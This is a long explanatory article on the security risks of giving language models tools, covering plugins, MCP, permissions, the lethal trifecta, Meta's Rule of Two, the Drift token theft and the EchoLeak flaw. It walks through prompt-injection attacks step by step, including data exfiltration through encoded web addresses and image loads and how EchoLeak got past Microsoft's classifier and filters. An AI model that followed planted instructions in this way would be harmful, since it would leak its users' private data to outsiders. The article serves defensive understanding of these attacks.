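# Tools, Plugins and Permissions for Language Models: The Added Danger and What to Keep Out of Reach

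## How a language model acts through tools

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. If it writes "I have paid the invoice", that does not move any money. For the model to affect anything outside the conversation, a developer has to add ordinary software that treats certain parts of its output as requests and carries them out. Each function that this software can run on request is a *tool*, such as a search, a database query or a payment. Products such as ChatGPT are *assistants*, which use a language model to answer a user and may call tools to do so. An *agent* is an assistant that takes many steps in a row, choosing each one based on the results of the last.

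OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the post that announced the first widely used tool system for a language model, explains that a model by itself can only "emit text", and something else has to follow any instructions the text contains. Without tools, the user becomes the model's hands, as Granados (2026) puts it in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, and opens the calendar, creates the ticket and sends the email one step at a time. This is tedious, but a person who types each command has a chance to notice that one of them deletes the customer table. A tool removes the tedium, but it also removes this check unless the developer deliberately builds it back in.

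### One call, step by step

Suppose an online shop gives its assistant a tool for refunds. Before a customer types anything, the shop's application places a description of that tool in the *prompt*, the whole text that the model receives. According to *Function calling*, OpenAI's current guide for developers, a tool definition has a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. OpenAI inserts these definitions into the system message (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation) and charges the developer for them by length, like any other text. If the description is wrong, the model has little else to rely on when deciding how to use the tool. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six cyber-security agencies from five countries warn that agents choose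 tools with persuasive descriptions more often, whether or not the descriptions are honest.

A customer writes that a parcel never came. The model may answer in ordinary words, or it may produce a *tool call*, which is structured text containing the function's name, its arguments (such as an order number and an amount) and an identifier for the request. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* gives a small example. With a clock function available, the model answers "Hello" with a greeting and "What time is it?" with a request to run the clock. The model's output determines which happens, not a rule in the developer's code.

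At this point no refund has happened. The request goes to the *host*, the application that runs the conversation and holds the connections to other systems. OpenAI leaves the next step to the developer: "you must execute it and return the result." The host's code can check that the function exists, that the arguments fit the schema and that the order belongs to this customer. It can also stop and ask an employee. Then it runs the function with a *credential*, which is a password, key or token that proves to the payment system that the request is allowed. The payment system checks the credential but has no access to the conversation, so it treats the refund request as the shop's, whatever text led the model to write it.

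The result goes back into the prompt as more text. The host sends the model the tool definitions, the customer's message, the call and its result, and the model either replies to the customer or makes another call. The design doesn't limit the number of rounds, and an agent is this same loop running for a long time. The current specification of the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting tools, recommends that applications also pass execution errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. The model may therefore follow a refused call with a slightly different one.

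Because only the host can act, much of a tool's safety depends on ordinary code. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model supply an argument that the code already has. If the customer has picked an order from a menu, the refund function the model calls should have no order number parameter, and the code should fill in the number. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also improves security, because no text in the prompt can then direct the refund to somebody else's order.

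The loop also has a weakness that ordinary software mostly lacks, because instructions from the shop, messages from customers and results from tools all reach the model as one run of text. In *prompt injection*, an outsider exploits this by placing instructions in something the model reads, and the model follows them. The six agencies give the example of a phishing email whose instructions lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

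### The plugins of 2023

On 23 March 2023, OpenAI began letting a small group of users and developers connect ChatGPT to outside services through *plugins*. A plugin is a packaged set of tools, often made by a third party, that a user or company connects to an assistant. Twelve companies built the first ones, including Expedia, Instacart, OpenTable, Slack and Zapier.

A developer who already had a web API (an interface through which other programs can use a service) needed only two more files to make a plugin. One was a technical specification of the API. The other was the manifest, a short file that held the plugin's name, the address of the specification, the method of authentication, a contact address and two descriptions of the plugin, one for people and one for the model. In OpenAI's sample manifest for a to-do list, the description for people is "Manages your TODOs!" and the one for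 the model is a separate sentence. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, quotes the documentation of the time as saying that OpenAI would inject a compact description of the plugin into a message to ChatGPT, "invisible to end users". Users could therefore choose which plugins to switch on, but did not see the text the model used to decide when to call them.

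OpenAI ran two plugins itself and restricted them more tightly. The web browser ran in a service separate from the rest of OpenAI's infrastructure and could make only GET requests, which fetch pages. It could not submit forms, so it could not place an order or post a comment. OpenAI said this reduced certain risks without eliminating them. That was right, because a web address can itself contain data, and a request to fetch a page can therefore send a message to the site's owner.

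The code interpreter ran Python programs that the model wrote in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. The sandbox had a temporary disk, capped resources and no internet access. OpenAI conceded that the lack of internet access made the interpreter less useful, but called this the right tradeoff to start with. The interpreter could do almost anything to its own files but could not reach anyone else's, while the browser plugin could look at the outside world but change very little there.

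Third-party plugins had no comparable restrictions. OpenAI required users to confirm POST requests, which submit data, but otherwise a plugin could do whatever its API allowed. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2024) note in *LLM Platform Security* that arbitrary outside developers wrote these plugins, so neither the platform nor the user could simply trust them. Before the launch, OpenAI's own testers had found ways to abuse plugins, including for fraudulent email.

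The experiment lasted about a year. According to the forum notice *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, users could not start new plugin conversations from 19 March 2024, and existing ones ended on 9 April.

### What came after

The loop remained in use after the product ended, because function calling gives the same mechanism to any developer who builds on a model, without a plugin store. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) so that a toolmaker could write one connection that works in many assistants. Model Context Protocol (2025) defines a host application that contains a client, which connects to servers that each offer tools or data. The client requests a server's list of tools, passes the list to the model, and forwards the model's calls.

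Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026, version dated 28 July) calls these tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a command from the user for each one. It recommends (SHOULD) that a person always be able to refuse a call, but requires (MUST) servers to validate inputs and enforce access controls. The standard leaves the design of the interaction to each application, so one assistant may ask before every payment while another connected to the same server asks before none. The list of tools may also change over time, so a server may later offer tools that a company did not examine when connecting it.

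The scale of tool access has grown a lot. For example, Zapier, a company that links online services to one another, now sends users of its old ChatGPT plugin to an MCP server that it says covers more than 9,000 apps and 40,000 actions.

OpenAI next introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a user could configure for one purpose and connect to outside APIs. It is now retiring them too and moving their makers to a new generation of plugins. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives a standard end date of 11 December 2026. The company had brought back the word "plugin" in March 2026, when it released plugins for its coding agent, Codex, as Neowin's *OpenAI launches Codex plugins to streamline developer workflows* reports. ChatGPT and Codex now share one directory. OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* says a plugin may contain skills (written instructions for a type of work), an MCP server, or both.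 Some plugins connect to no outside service. OpenAI calls the part that does connect to one an *app*, while other companies call it a connector or integration. For anyone who has to approve one of these, the label matters less than whether it gives access to a live account.

The newest tools are much less restricted than those of 2023. The featured items in OpenAI's *Plugins* include one that controls Mac applications and one that controls the Chrome browser. Both are examples of *computer use*, in which the model works through the screen as a person would, so it isn't limited to a short list of functions. Its *reach*, meaning everything it could read or change whether or not the task requires it, is nearly as wide as the logged-in person's. Codex, a successor to the sealed interpreter, runs on the user's own machine. In the mode OpenAI suggests for most tasks, it can edit files and run routine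 commands in its current workspace, and it asks before using the internet or leaving the workspace.

A model can also now start using tools without a new request from the user. In 2023 OpenAI wrote of plugins that act "in response to a user's explicit request". OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes tasks that an eligible user can set to start whenever a new Gmail or Slack message arrives, or when there is activity on a proposed code change. The user still writes the task, and it pauses if an action needs approval, but a stranger can now start it by sending an email.

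### Reading, writing, sending and moving things

Tools differ in what they do to the world, and this is the distinction that matters most when deciding which ones a model can access. Reading tools fetch information and leave the source unchanged. Writing tools create, change or delete something, such as a file, a calendar entry or a database row. Sending tools deliver something to another party, such as an email, an invitation or a payment, and the sender often cannot get it back. Other tools act on physical equipment. The only such tool in OpenAI's function-calling guide is a light switch, which the guide uses to illustrate badly designed arguments, but the mechanism would be the same for a pump or a door.

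Reading through a tool can also send information out. A search engine receives the query, and OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may use information from connected apps when it writes web searches. When ChatGPT calls an app, the app may receive details from the conversation or from ChatGPT's stored memories of the user. A "read-only" connection means that the source will stay unchanged, but it doesn't limit where the contents go afterwards.

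The type of action also doesn't determine how bad a mistake would be. Changing a shopping list and changing a company's only backup are both write actions, but a mistake in the backup could do far more harm. A *critical system* is one whose misuse or failure could cause severe harm that is hard to reverse, such as a power-grid controller, a payment system or a company's only copy of its records. The six agencies say that agents are increasingly used in critical infrastructure and defence.

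### The user's permissions and the model's

A *permission* is the right to read or change a particular resource, and a credential usually carries it. When someone connects a mailbox to an assistant, they sign in and authorise the connection, and the model's calls then run with the rights the mailbox provider has granted. Those rights may match the person's own, or be narrower if the connection allows only reading. They can also be wider, because some connections run on an account that an administrator set up for everybody. The agencies mention a calendar bot that can see all meetings in an organisation, when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

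OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* uses "app permissions" to mean settings such as "Always ask" and "Allow all actions", which control when ChatGPT stops for approval. The term can mislead because these settings do not change what the connected account can reach. To reduce that access, the user has to disconnect the account or grant the connection less access in the first place.

Broad permissions create the *confused deputy* problem, which was known in computer security long before language models. A confused deputy is a program with more permissions than the person who tricks it into using them. The agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere on the company's machines. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, although the employee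 had no right to delete the logs.

*Least privilege* is the rule that each program or person gets only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* says plugin builders should follow this rule and check the permissions again on every call. The shop's refund tool would then have a credential that can refund an order but cannot open the customer list or change a price.

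## Working out what each connection adds to the danger

A narrow credential limits what the shop's refund tool can do, but most assistants have several tools, and the danger of one depends on the others. A tool that reads web pages does little harm alone, and so does a tool that reads a mailbox. If an assistant has both, instructions on a stranger's web page can lead it to send out the owner's mail by copying it into a web address. Each connection makes a language model more dangerous by an amount that depends on what the assistant can already read and where it can already send things. Whoever approves the connection can work this out beforehand.

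### The arguments of 2023

In its launch post for plugins, OpenAI reported that besides the fraudulent email, testers found that plugins without safeguards could carry out "sophisticated prompt injection", send spam, get past the model's safety restrictions and misuse the information that users sent them. The company also warned that plugins could help people defraud or mislead others, and that a model with more uses might do accidental harm in more places. It still launched plugins, but slowly and with restrictions, so that it could study these problems in use.

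*AI Safety Newsletter #1*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, objected to the whole idea of plugins that spring. It argued that as long as a model could only write text, a person had to step in before anything happened. One prominent proposal for controlling much more capable systems would keep them in a "box" that lets out only text, and plugins open that box before those systems arrive. The Center added that people already knew how to *jailbreak* GPT-4, or word a request so that the model ignores its safety training, so a model that could describe something dangerous might now also do it. Other models with weaker safety training could use the same connections. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic gave its model access to more than 5,000 apps through Zapier, and the Center thought OpenAI's decision had probably put pressure on Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, a safety expert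 who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, told the Financial Times (2023) that plug-ins risked a world in which humans were "out of the loop".

A model without plugins was never very well contained, since a person who copies its code and runs it unread provides no check either. OpenAI could also point to its rule that a plugin had to ask for confirmation before changing a user's data, but the store did not reliably enforce it. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, a ChatGPT user found that a conversation had created an issue (a public report or request) on the code-hosting site GitHub, apparently by accident, while two plugins were switched on. OpenAI removed one of them, Chat With Code, a few hours after the story reached the front page of Hacker News, because the plugin did not ask for confirmation. The Center was also right about other models,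 since a single MCP server can now serve many assistants.

Bruce Schneier, a security writer, and Nathan Sanders made a narrower claim that September in *LLMs and Tool Use*, published on Schneier on Security. They wrote that tools that look things up, calculate or read sensors carry only a little risk, that tools that send messages to other people or move physical objects carry much more, and that combining the two kinds "amplifies the risks of each". They imagined a model that finds a person's phone number, calls and secretly records their voice, guesses their bank, imitates them to get the password reset and then empties the account. Each step uses a simple tool. They said that nobody yet knew how well such attempts would work, but readers can check their claim about the risks of different tools against actual products.

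### What one plugin store contained

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner did much of that checking in the summer of 2023. They first listed possible attacks by considering what plugins, users and the platform could do to one another, and by borrowing problems already known from phones and the web. Then they read the manifest and technical specification of each of the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on 6 June, plus a few added later. When a plugin looked capable of one of the attacks, they installed it in ChatGPT and tried it. They revised the list when an attack turned out to be impossible or when they found a new one.

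The published version of the study by Iqbal and colleagues counts the plugins with the capability for each type of attack. These are the largest groups, together with the smaller one that gives control of a machine:

| What an attacker could do | Plugins | How it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate the user | 37 | A travel plugin shows the most profitable flight instead of the cheapest |
| Collect too much data | 35 | The specification requests the whole message when a keyword would do |
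| Take over the user's account on another service | 27 | The plugin misuses access that the user granted it |
| Capture all requests on a topic | 14 | The description leads the model to prefer this plugin |
| Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 | The description mentions a better-known service |
| Take over the ChatGPT session | 6 | The description contains instructions to the model |
| Take over the user's machine | 2 | The plugin collects passwords or keys for it |

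So roughly one plugin in seven could have manipulated its users. The researchers did not assume that the developers were malicious, since a risky design may come from a bug or poor practice. The figures describe what the store's plugins made possible but don't measure how often anyone used it.

A plugin can affect more than its own task. AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, had an instruction in its own description that ChatGPT should always reply in English. When AMZPRO was switched on, even if it was never called, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session, whatever language the user wrote in. That instruction was harmless, but a harmful one could have worked the same way. A plugin can also interfere with other plugins. Tira sold beauty products from its own site, and Jio offered products from that site and others. When a user had both and asked specifically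 for Tira, ChatGPT sent the request to Jio. Anyone who approves a connection therefore has to consider how it affects the whole assistant.

Other plugins received far more data than their users may have realised. PDF Exporter, which turned conversations into PDF files, received the whole conversation. In the fuller preprint of the study, Iqbal and colleagues describe a test in which ChatGPT sent the plugin a conversation containing login credentials. According to its privacy policy, the plugin did not collect personal information. ChatSSHPlug, which managed remote computers, asked users outright for a password or private key.

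The researchers reported these issues to OpenAI before publishing, and OpenAI answered that they did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that users and plugins were at risk as well as the platform. Theirs is the better argument, since a plugin can collect passwords while the platform itself remains secure. Review was also unlikely to get easier, because the store had 799 plugins by 1 August, about three times as many as eight weeks earlier.

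### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Plugins can be used to steal data even when none of them is malicious. *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, by the software developer Simon Willison, describes the first working example he had seen, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated in May 2023 with two ordinary plugins. WebPilot fetched web pages, and Zapier could read the user's Gmail. ChatGPT used WebPilot to open a page on which Rehberger had planted instructions. It followed them, using Zapier to get the latest email, then summarised the email in 20 words, encoded the summary and added it to the end of a web address. It then had WebPilot fetch that address, which sent the text to whoever ran the site. Just by fetching pages, WebPilot both brought in the instructions and sent out the summary.

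*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) draws a general test from cases like this. An assistant is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could control, such as a web page, a shared document or an email from a stranger, and it is where prompt injection starts. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, because the attacker then has no private data to take, nowhere to put the instructions or no way to get the data out.

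Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found the problem by mid-2025, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, since they could not stop the model from following the instructions. A vendor can do this only within its own product, not for a user who combines a mail server from one supplier with a web tool from another, as MCP encourages. Sometimes a single connection is enough to create the danger. GitHub's official MCP server could read both private code and public issues, which anyone can write, and could publish changes that exposed the private material.

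People most often overlook the ways a tool can send data out. According to Willison, any tool that can make a web request will do, whether it calls another service, loads an image or only offers the user a link to click. A tool labelled "read-only", such as search, may therefore be all an attacker needs. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes an attack by the security company PromptArmor on Antigravity, Google's programming environment, that used an online guide and a browser, both normal things for a programmer to want. PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type in the guide, and these led Google's model to collect credentials and code from the user's files and send them out by opening a malicious site in the browser.

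### Counting the paths through an office assistant

Most useful assistants have all three parts of the trifecta, but counting the possible leak paths gives a way to compare two versions of the same assistant. An office assistant might read two untrusted sources (incoming email and web pages), have access to three private ones (the mailbox, shared files and payment records), and send data out through four channels (email, web requests, calendar invitations and payments). A leak needs one of each, so there are 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 possible paths. In one of them, instructions on a web page cause the assistant to copy customers' names from the payment records into the notes of a calendar invitation to the attacker.

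| Version of the assistant | Untrusted sources | Private sources | Outward channels | Leak paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 2 | 3 | 4 | 24 |
| With a fifth outward channel | 2 | 3 | 5 | 30 |
| Without the payment records | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Without web access | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Without any email connection | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Without any outward channel | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A fifth channel, such as a chat system that includes people outside the company, adds 6 paths because it combines with each of the 2 × 3 pairs already there. The same chat system would add none to an assistant that reads only public web pages. In practice, Schneier and Sanders's claim about combinations means that one can't give each tool a fixed danger score and add up the scores.

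Removing web access eliminates 15 of the 24 paths, because the web is both an untrusted source and a channel. Removing email entirely eliminates 18, because email brings in strangers' text, exposes the mailbox and can send messages. That makes email the connection to question first, though an office would also miss it most.

The number of paths doesn't measure the probability of a leak, so an assistant with 24 paths isn't 24 times as likely to leak as an assistant with one. A single planted email may try several paths at once, and the attacker needs only one of them to work. Going from 24 to 9 may therefore change the odds very little if most attackers would have used email anyway. Going to zero leaves no path to try, provided the person who removed the channels also accounted for image loading, clickable links and search queries. The paths also differ in how much text they can carry. A web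 request can hold a good deal, while the reference line on a payment has room for only a few words.

The count also leaves out harm that isn't a leak. If an attacker uses an email to trick the assistant into paying a false invoice, they get the money without reading anything private. The combinations to count for this kind of harm pair an untrusted source with an action. The original assistant has 2 × 4 = 8 such pairs, two of which end in a payment.

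### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover such actions. It lists three properties an agent can have: (A) it can process untrustworthy inputs, (B) it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and (C) it can "change state or communicate externally". Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a bank balance. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session, meaning one continuous prompt. If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised, with a person or some other reliable check approving what it does.

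Meta's example is an email assistant, which has all three properties. An attacker sends it a spam message with instructions to send back the private contents of the inbox. The developer can prevent this in several ways. The assistant could process mail only from trusted senders, so the spam never reaches the model. It could run without real data, for instance in a test environment, so there is nothing worth taking. Or it could read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

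In the office count, each of these options is meant to set one of the three factors to zero. That can fail if a trusted sender has lost control of their mailbox, or if the person approving drafts stops reading them. Meta acknowledges the second problem, noting that a compliant design can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. Removing a channel altogether is more reliable than having a person approve what passes through it.

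The properties can change during a session. Meta describes an agent that starts with access to the open internet and no private data, then makes a one-way switch that gives it access to internal systems and at the same time removes its ability to communicate. Text from the web, including any instructions in it, may still be in the prompt after the switch, but it can no longer make the agent send anything out. A developer could run much of the office assistant's research this way and still let it draft replies from the company's files for a person to send.

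Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule because his trifecta covers only data theft, while Meta's third property brings in other harmful actions. In a later addition to the post, he objected that Meta's diagram marks the pair A and C as safe, although an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change things can do harm without access to anything private. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Property B includes "sensitive systems" as well as private data, so an agent that can alter the payroll has B even if it can't read salaries. But under any definition, a research agent that fills in forms on the open web, which Meta gives as an acceptable A and C design, could follow a planted instruction to post spam or file false complaints in its owner's name. The rule is best used for the most serious outcomes, which is what Meta claims for it. It doesn't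 cover an agent's own mistakes, such as an accidental deletion, or permissions that are wider than the task requires.

### A theft through the supplier

The trifecta and the Rule of Two both assume that the attacker works through the model. In August 2025 an attacker stole data from many companies through an AI product without having to trick a model. The product was Drift, an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Customers connected Drift to their other systems, above all to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records and support cases. Each connection used an *OAuth token*, a credential that a service issues so that another program can act on an account without the password. Drift had to store these tokens to work, so one supplier held credentials for many companies.

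The attacker first broke into the supplier, Salesloft. According to a company statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, somebody got into its GitHub account between March and June 2025, downloaded content from its code repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. From there the attacker reached Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services and took customers' tokens. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

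Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes how the attacker used the tokens to query customers' Salesforce systems from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. The attacker first counted the accounts, users and support cases, then exported them in bulk. Google's analysts think the main purpose was to find more credentials. The attacker searched the stolen data for Amazon keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

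Customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into support cases. Cloudflare (2025), a web infrastructure company that used Salesforce for customer support, was one of the victims. It searched the stolen data and found 104 of its own API tokens. It saw no suspicious activity involving them and replaced them all. A buyer who had classed Drift's connection as access to "customer contact details" would have missed these keys, each of which could have given access to another system.

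The theft also spread beyond Salesforce, although Salesloft had first indicated that customers without the Salesforce connection were safe. On 28 August Google's analysts reported that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They now advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. The attacker could read only the mailboxes that customers had specifically connected to Drift, and could not get into other accounts in the same company, so the connections each customer had made determined how much of their Google data the supplier's break-in exposed.

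Iqbal and colleagues had warned two years earlier that an attacker could steal users' credentials from even a trustworthy plugin developer. They recommended OAuth as an alternative to handing over passwords. OAuth is safer because a company can revoke a token without changing its passwords, and can limit what the token opens. But Drift's customers were using OAuth, and the stolen tokens still worked, because a service that receives a valid token can't easily detect that it was stolen. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) now tells security teams that a valid credential may give access to a system but doesn't establish which actions its holder may take.

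In this kind of attack, each account that a customer connects through the supplier gives a thief one more to open, whatever the others are, so the danger adds up instead of multiplying. The last row of the office table shows why this needs a separate check. An assistant with no outward channels has no leak paths, but if an outside supplier runs it and stores the credentials for the mailbox, the shared files and the payment records, a break-in at the supplier exposes all three. So for each connection the approver also has to find out who stores the credential and what it opens.

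### The case for connecting tools anyway

Tools can also make a model safer to use. A model without them answers from its training data, which may be out of date, and it may invent what it doesn't know. OpenAI argued in 2023 that plugins help with both problems, because the model can look up current facts and run calculations as code. Its browser plugin showed which sites it had visited and cited them, so a user could check an answer before relying on it. This reduces harm for a person asking about a medicine or a tax deadline, at least if they open the source.

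The argument holds for the tools it describes, which look things up and calculate. Assistants get these benefits without being able to send email or move money, and looking up public facts requires no private data. A search tool connected to nothing else has one or perhaps two parts of the trifecta. The argument is much weaker as a defence of a whole bundle of tools. Looking things up is also how strangers' text gets into the prompt, and in Rehberger's demonstration the attacker got in through the page-fetching plugin. Citations don't help there, because the theft happens before the user has an answer to check. The plugin store also shows that a connected source may be biased. Lexi Shopper, a plugin that recommended Amazon products, received requests even from users who had asked ChatGPT not to use any third-party service.

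A second defence is that an assistant with a user's permissions can do only what the user could already do, so a plugin that books flights or deletes files adds only convenience. This is mostly true when the user alone decides what the assistant does. Even then it may fail at scale, since a person who wants to send ten thousand fraudulent emails gains a lot from not having to write them.

The defence fails for everybody else who can influence the assistant. Once Rehberger's user had connected the two plugins, a stranger with a web page could read that person's mail, which had not been possible before, even though the permissions were the same. This is another case of the confused deputy, so the approver should compare what an outsider could do to the company before and after the connection, rather than comparing the assistant with its owner.

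The defence is stronger for suppliers. Drift's tokens would have been just as valuable to a thief if Drift had been a web form with no AI, and many companies already give similar tokens to payroll, marketing and calendar services. Adding another careful supplier increases a risk they have already accepted. But AI products tempt companies to connect more of their systems to a single supplier, because an assistant becomes more useful with every system it can access.

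Refusing every connection would also mean giving up a lot of value. The Center for AI Safety, which opposed plugins, cited an estimate that giving chatbots such tools raises the share of jobs they could affect from 14% to 46%. A company that wants much of that value has to connect something. It could start by giving the office assistant web search and no private data, or the shared files but neither email nor the web, since neither setup has a leak path. Combining web search and the shared files in the same assistant creates the risk of a leak, even when someone has a good reason to ask for both.

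## Assessing attacks through what the model reads

Whether a company should accept the risk of combining web search with its shared files depends on how often prompt injection works and what the attacker gets when it does.

### Instructions and data in one prompt

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research (the agency withholds his surname). He was writing for security staff who saw prompt injection as a new version of SQL injection, an attack they already knew how to stop. He calls that comparison dangerous.

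Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. A careless website builds its query by pasting whatever a visitor typed into the middle of a command. An attacker who types SQL instead of a name can make the database run it, and may be able to read or change everything stored there. The fix is a *parameterised query*, in which the website sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database always treats the text as a value and never as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this attack wherever programmers remember to use them.

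A language model doesn't separate instructions from data, because it predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word) from everything in its prompt at once. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so. Developers can put tags around outside text, train the model to give priority to their own instructions, or scan for suspicious content. He thinks these methods all try to impose a distinction that the technology doesn't have, and that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

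This shows that a model offers no guarantee against attacks, but it doesn't show that attacks must succeed often. People also read their manager's orders and their junk mail with the same eyes, and they rarely confuse the two. A model could in principle learn to do nearly as well. But training only makes such mistakes less frequent, whereas a parameterised query rules them out, so somebody has to measure how often a model makes them.

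David C also proposes a way to judge a system without measuring anything. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check the requester's rights, but he sees no such repair for a model. He therefore advises designers to assume, as the worst case, that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. For the office assistant, the worst case is a stranger who can read the mailbox, the shared files and the payment records, and send payments. If a company can't tolerate the risk that remains after its precautions, he says, the task may not be a good use of a language model.

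The worst case of almost any useful connection looks bad, so the rule is most useful for finding the one or two tools that make the worst case intolerable. Once those are removed, the likelihood of an attack matters in judging the rest. David C would rather rely on ordinary code that limits what the system can do than on keeping hostile text away from the model. He also recommends logging tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed calls may reveal the attack.

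He fears that the history of SQL injection will repeat itself. Researchers described that attack in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to rely on SQL without protection against the attack. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history. Outsiders can't use it, and in January 2025 it could not send email on its own. That month, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could still steal company data through it by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

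Ravia (2025), the team's head, describes the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The attacker could email an employee from any address, and the employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, its search brought up the email along with internal material. Instructions in the email led the model to pick out the most sensitive details it could see and put them in a web address in its answer. The employee's app then tried to load an image from that address, and this request carried the details to the attacker. The model also left the email out of the sources for its answer, so the employee had little reason to suspect anything.

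Microsoft had several reasonable defences, and the researchers got past them all. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email never mentioned AI and read like a note to its human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but missed some ways of writing them. The app loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request.

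Ravia says that, to his team's knowledge, neither administrators' settings nor changes in users' behaviour could have prevented the attack, so customers depended entirely on Microsoft to fix it. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the first repairs to April and the full fix, which Microsoft made on its own servers, to May, about four months after the report. Microsoft and the researchers disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The entry in GCVE (2025), a public register of software flaws, also shows that the US cyber-security agency CISA knew of no exploitation. Microsoft told the researchers that no customers were affected.

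EchoLeak is therefore a confirmed flaw in a widely used product, but no theft through it is known. Reddy and Gujral call it the first prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system, but Rehberger had demonstrated such an attack with ChatGPT plugins two years earlier. Unlike in that demonstration, the victim did not have to send the assistant to the attacker's page. Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) counts EchoLeak as another case of the lethal trifecta. An approver who had reviewed only Copilot's tools would have missed how the data got out, because it left through the display of the answer.

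### What a success rate counts

One demonstration doesn't show how often such attacks work. The best-known test for that is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with working tools and invented data. The agent gets an ordinary task, such as paying a bill. The software then plants text serving an attacker's goal, such as sending money to another account, in the material the agent will read.

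The researchers paired every ordinary task with every attacker's goal in the same workplace. The bank has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 cases, and the four workplaces together have 629. Ordinary code then checks the result, for instance whether the money moved. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

The attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best-performing agents of 2024, and in 8% once the researchers added a detector. Success rates varied widely. Against GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack workspace succeeded 92% of the time, probably because the attacker controlled much of what the agent read there. One goal in the travel agency, which required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's details, never succeeded. More capable models tended to be easier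 to attack, since weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task.

These rates come from prepared attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops a particular attack but fails against a new one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each one, the team chose the attack method that looked most promising. In a typical method, a program writes candidate texts, tests them on the system, and repeatedly rewrites the best ones.

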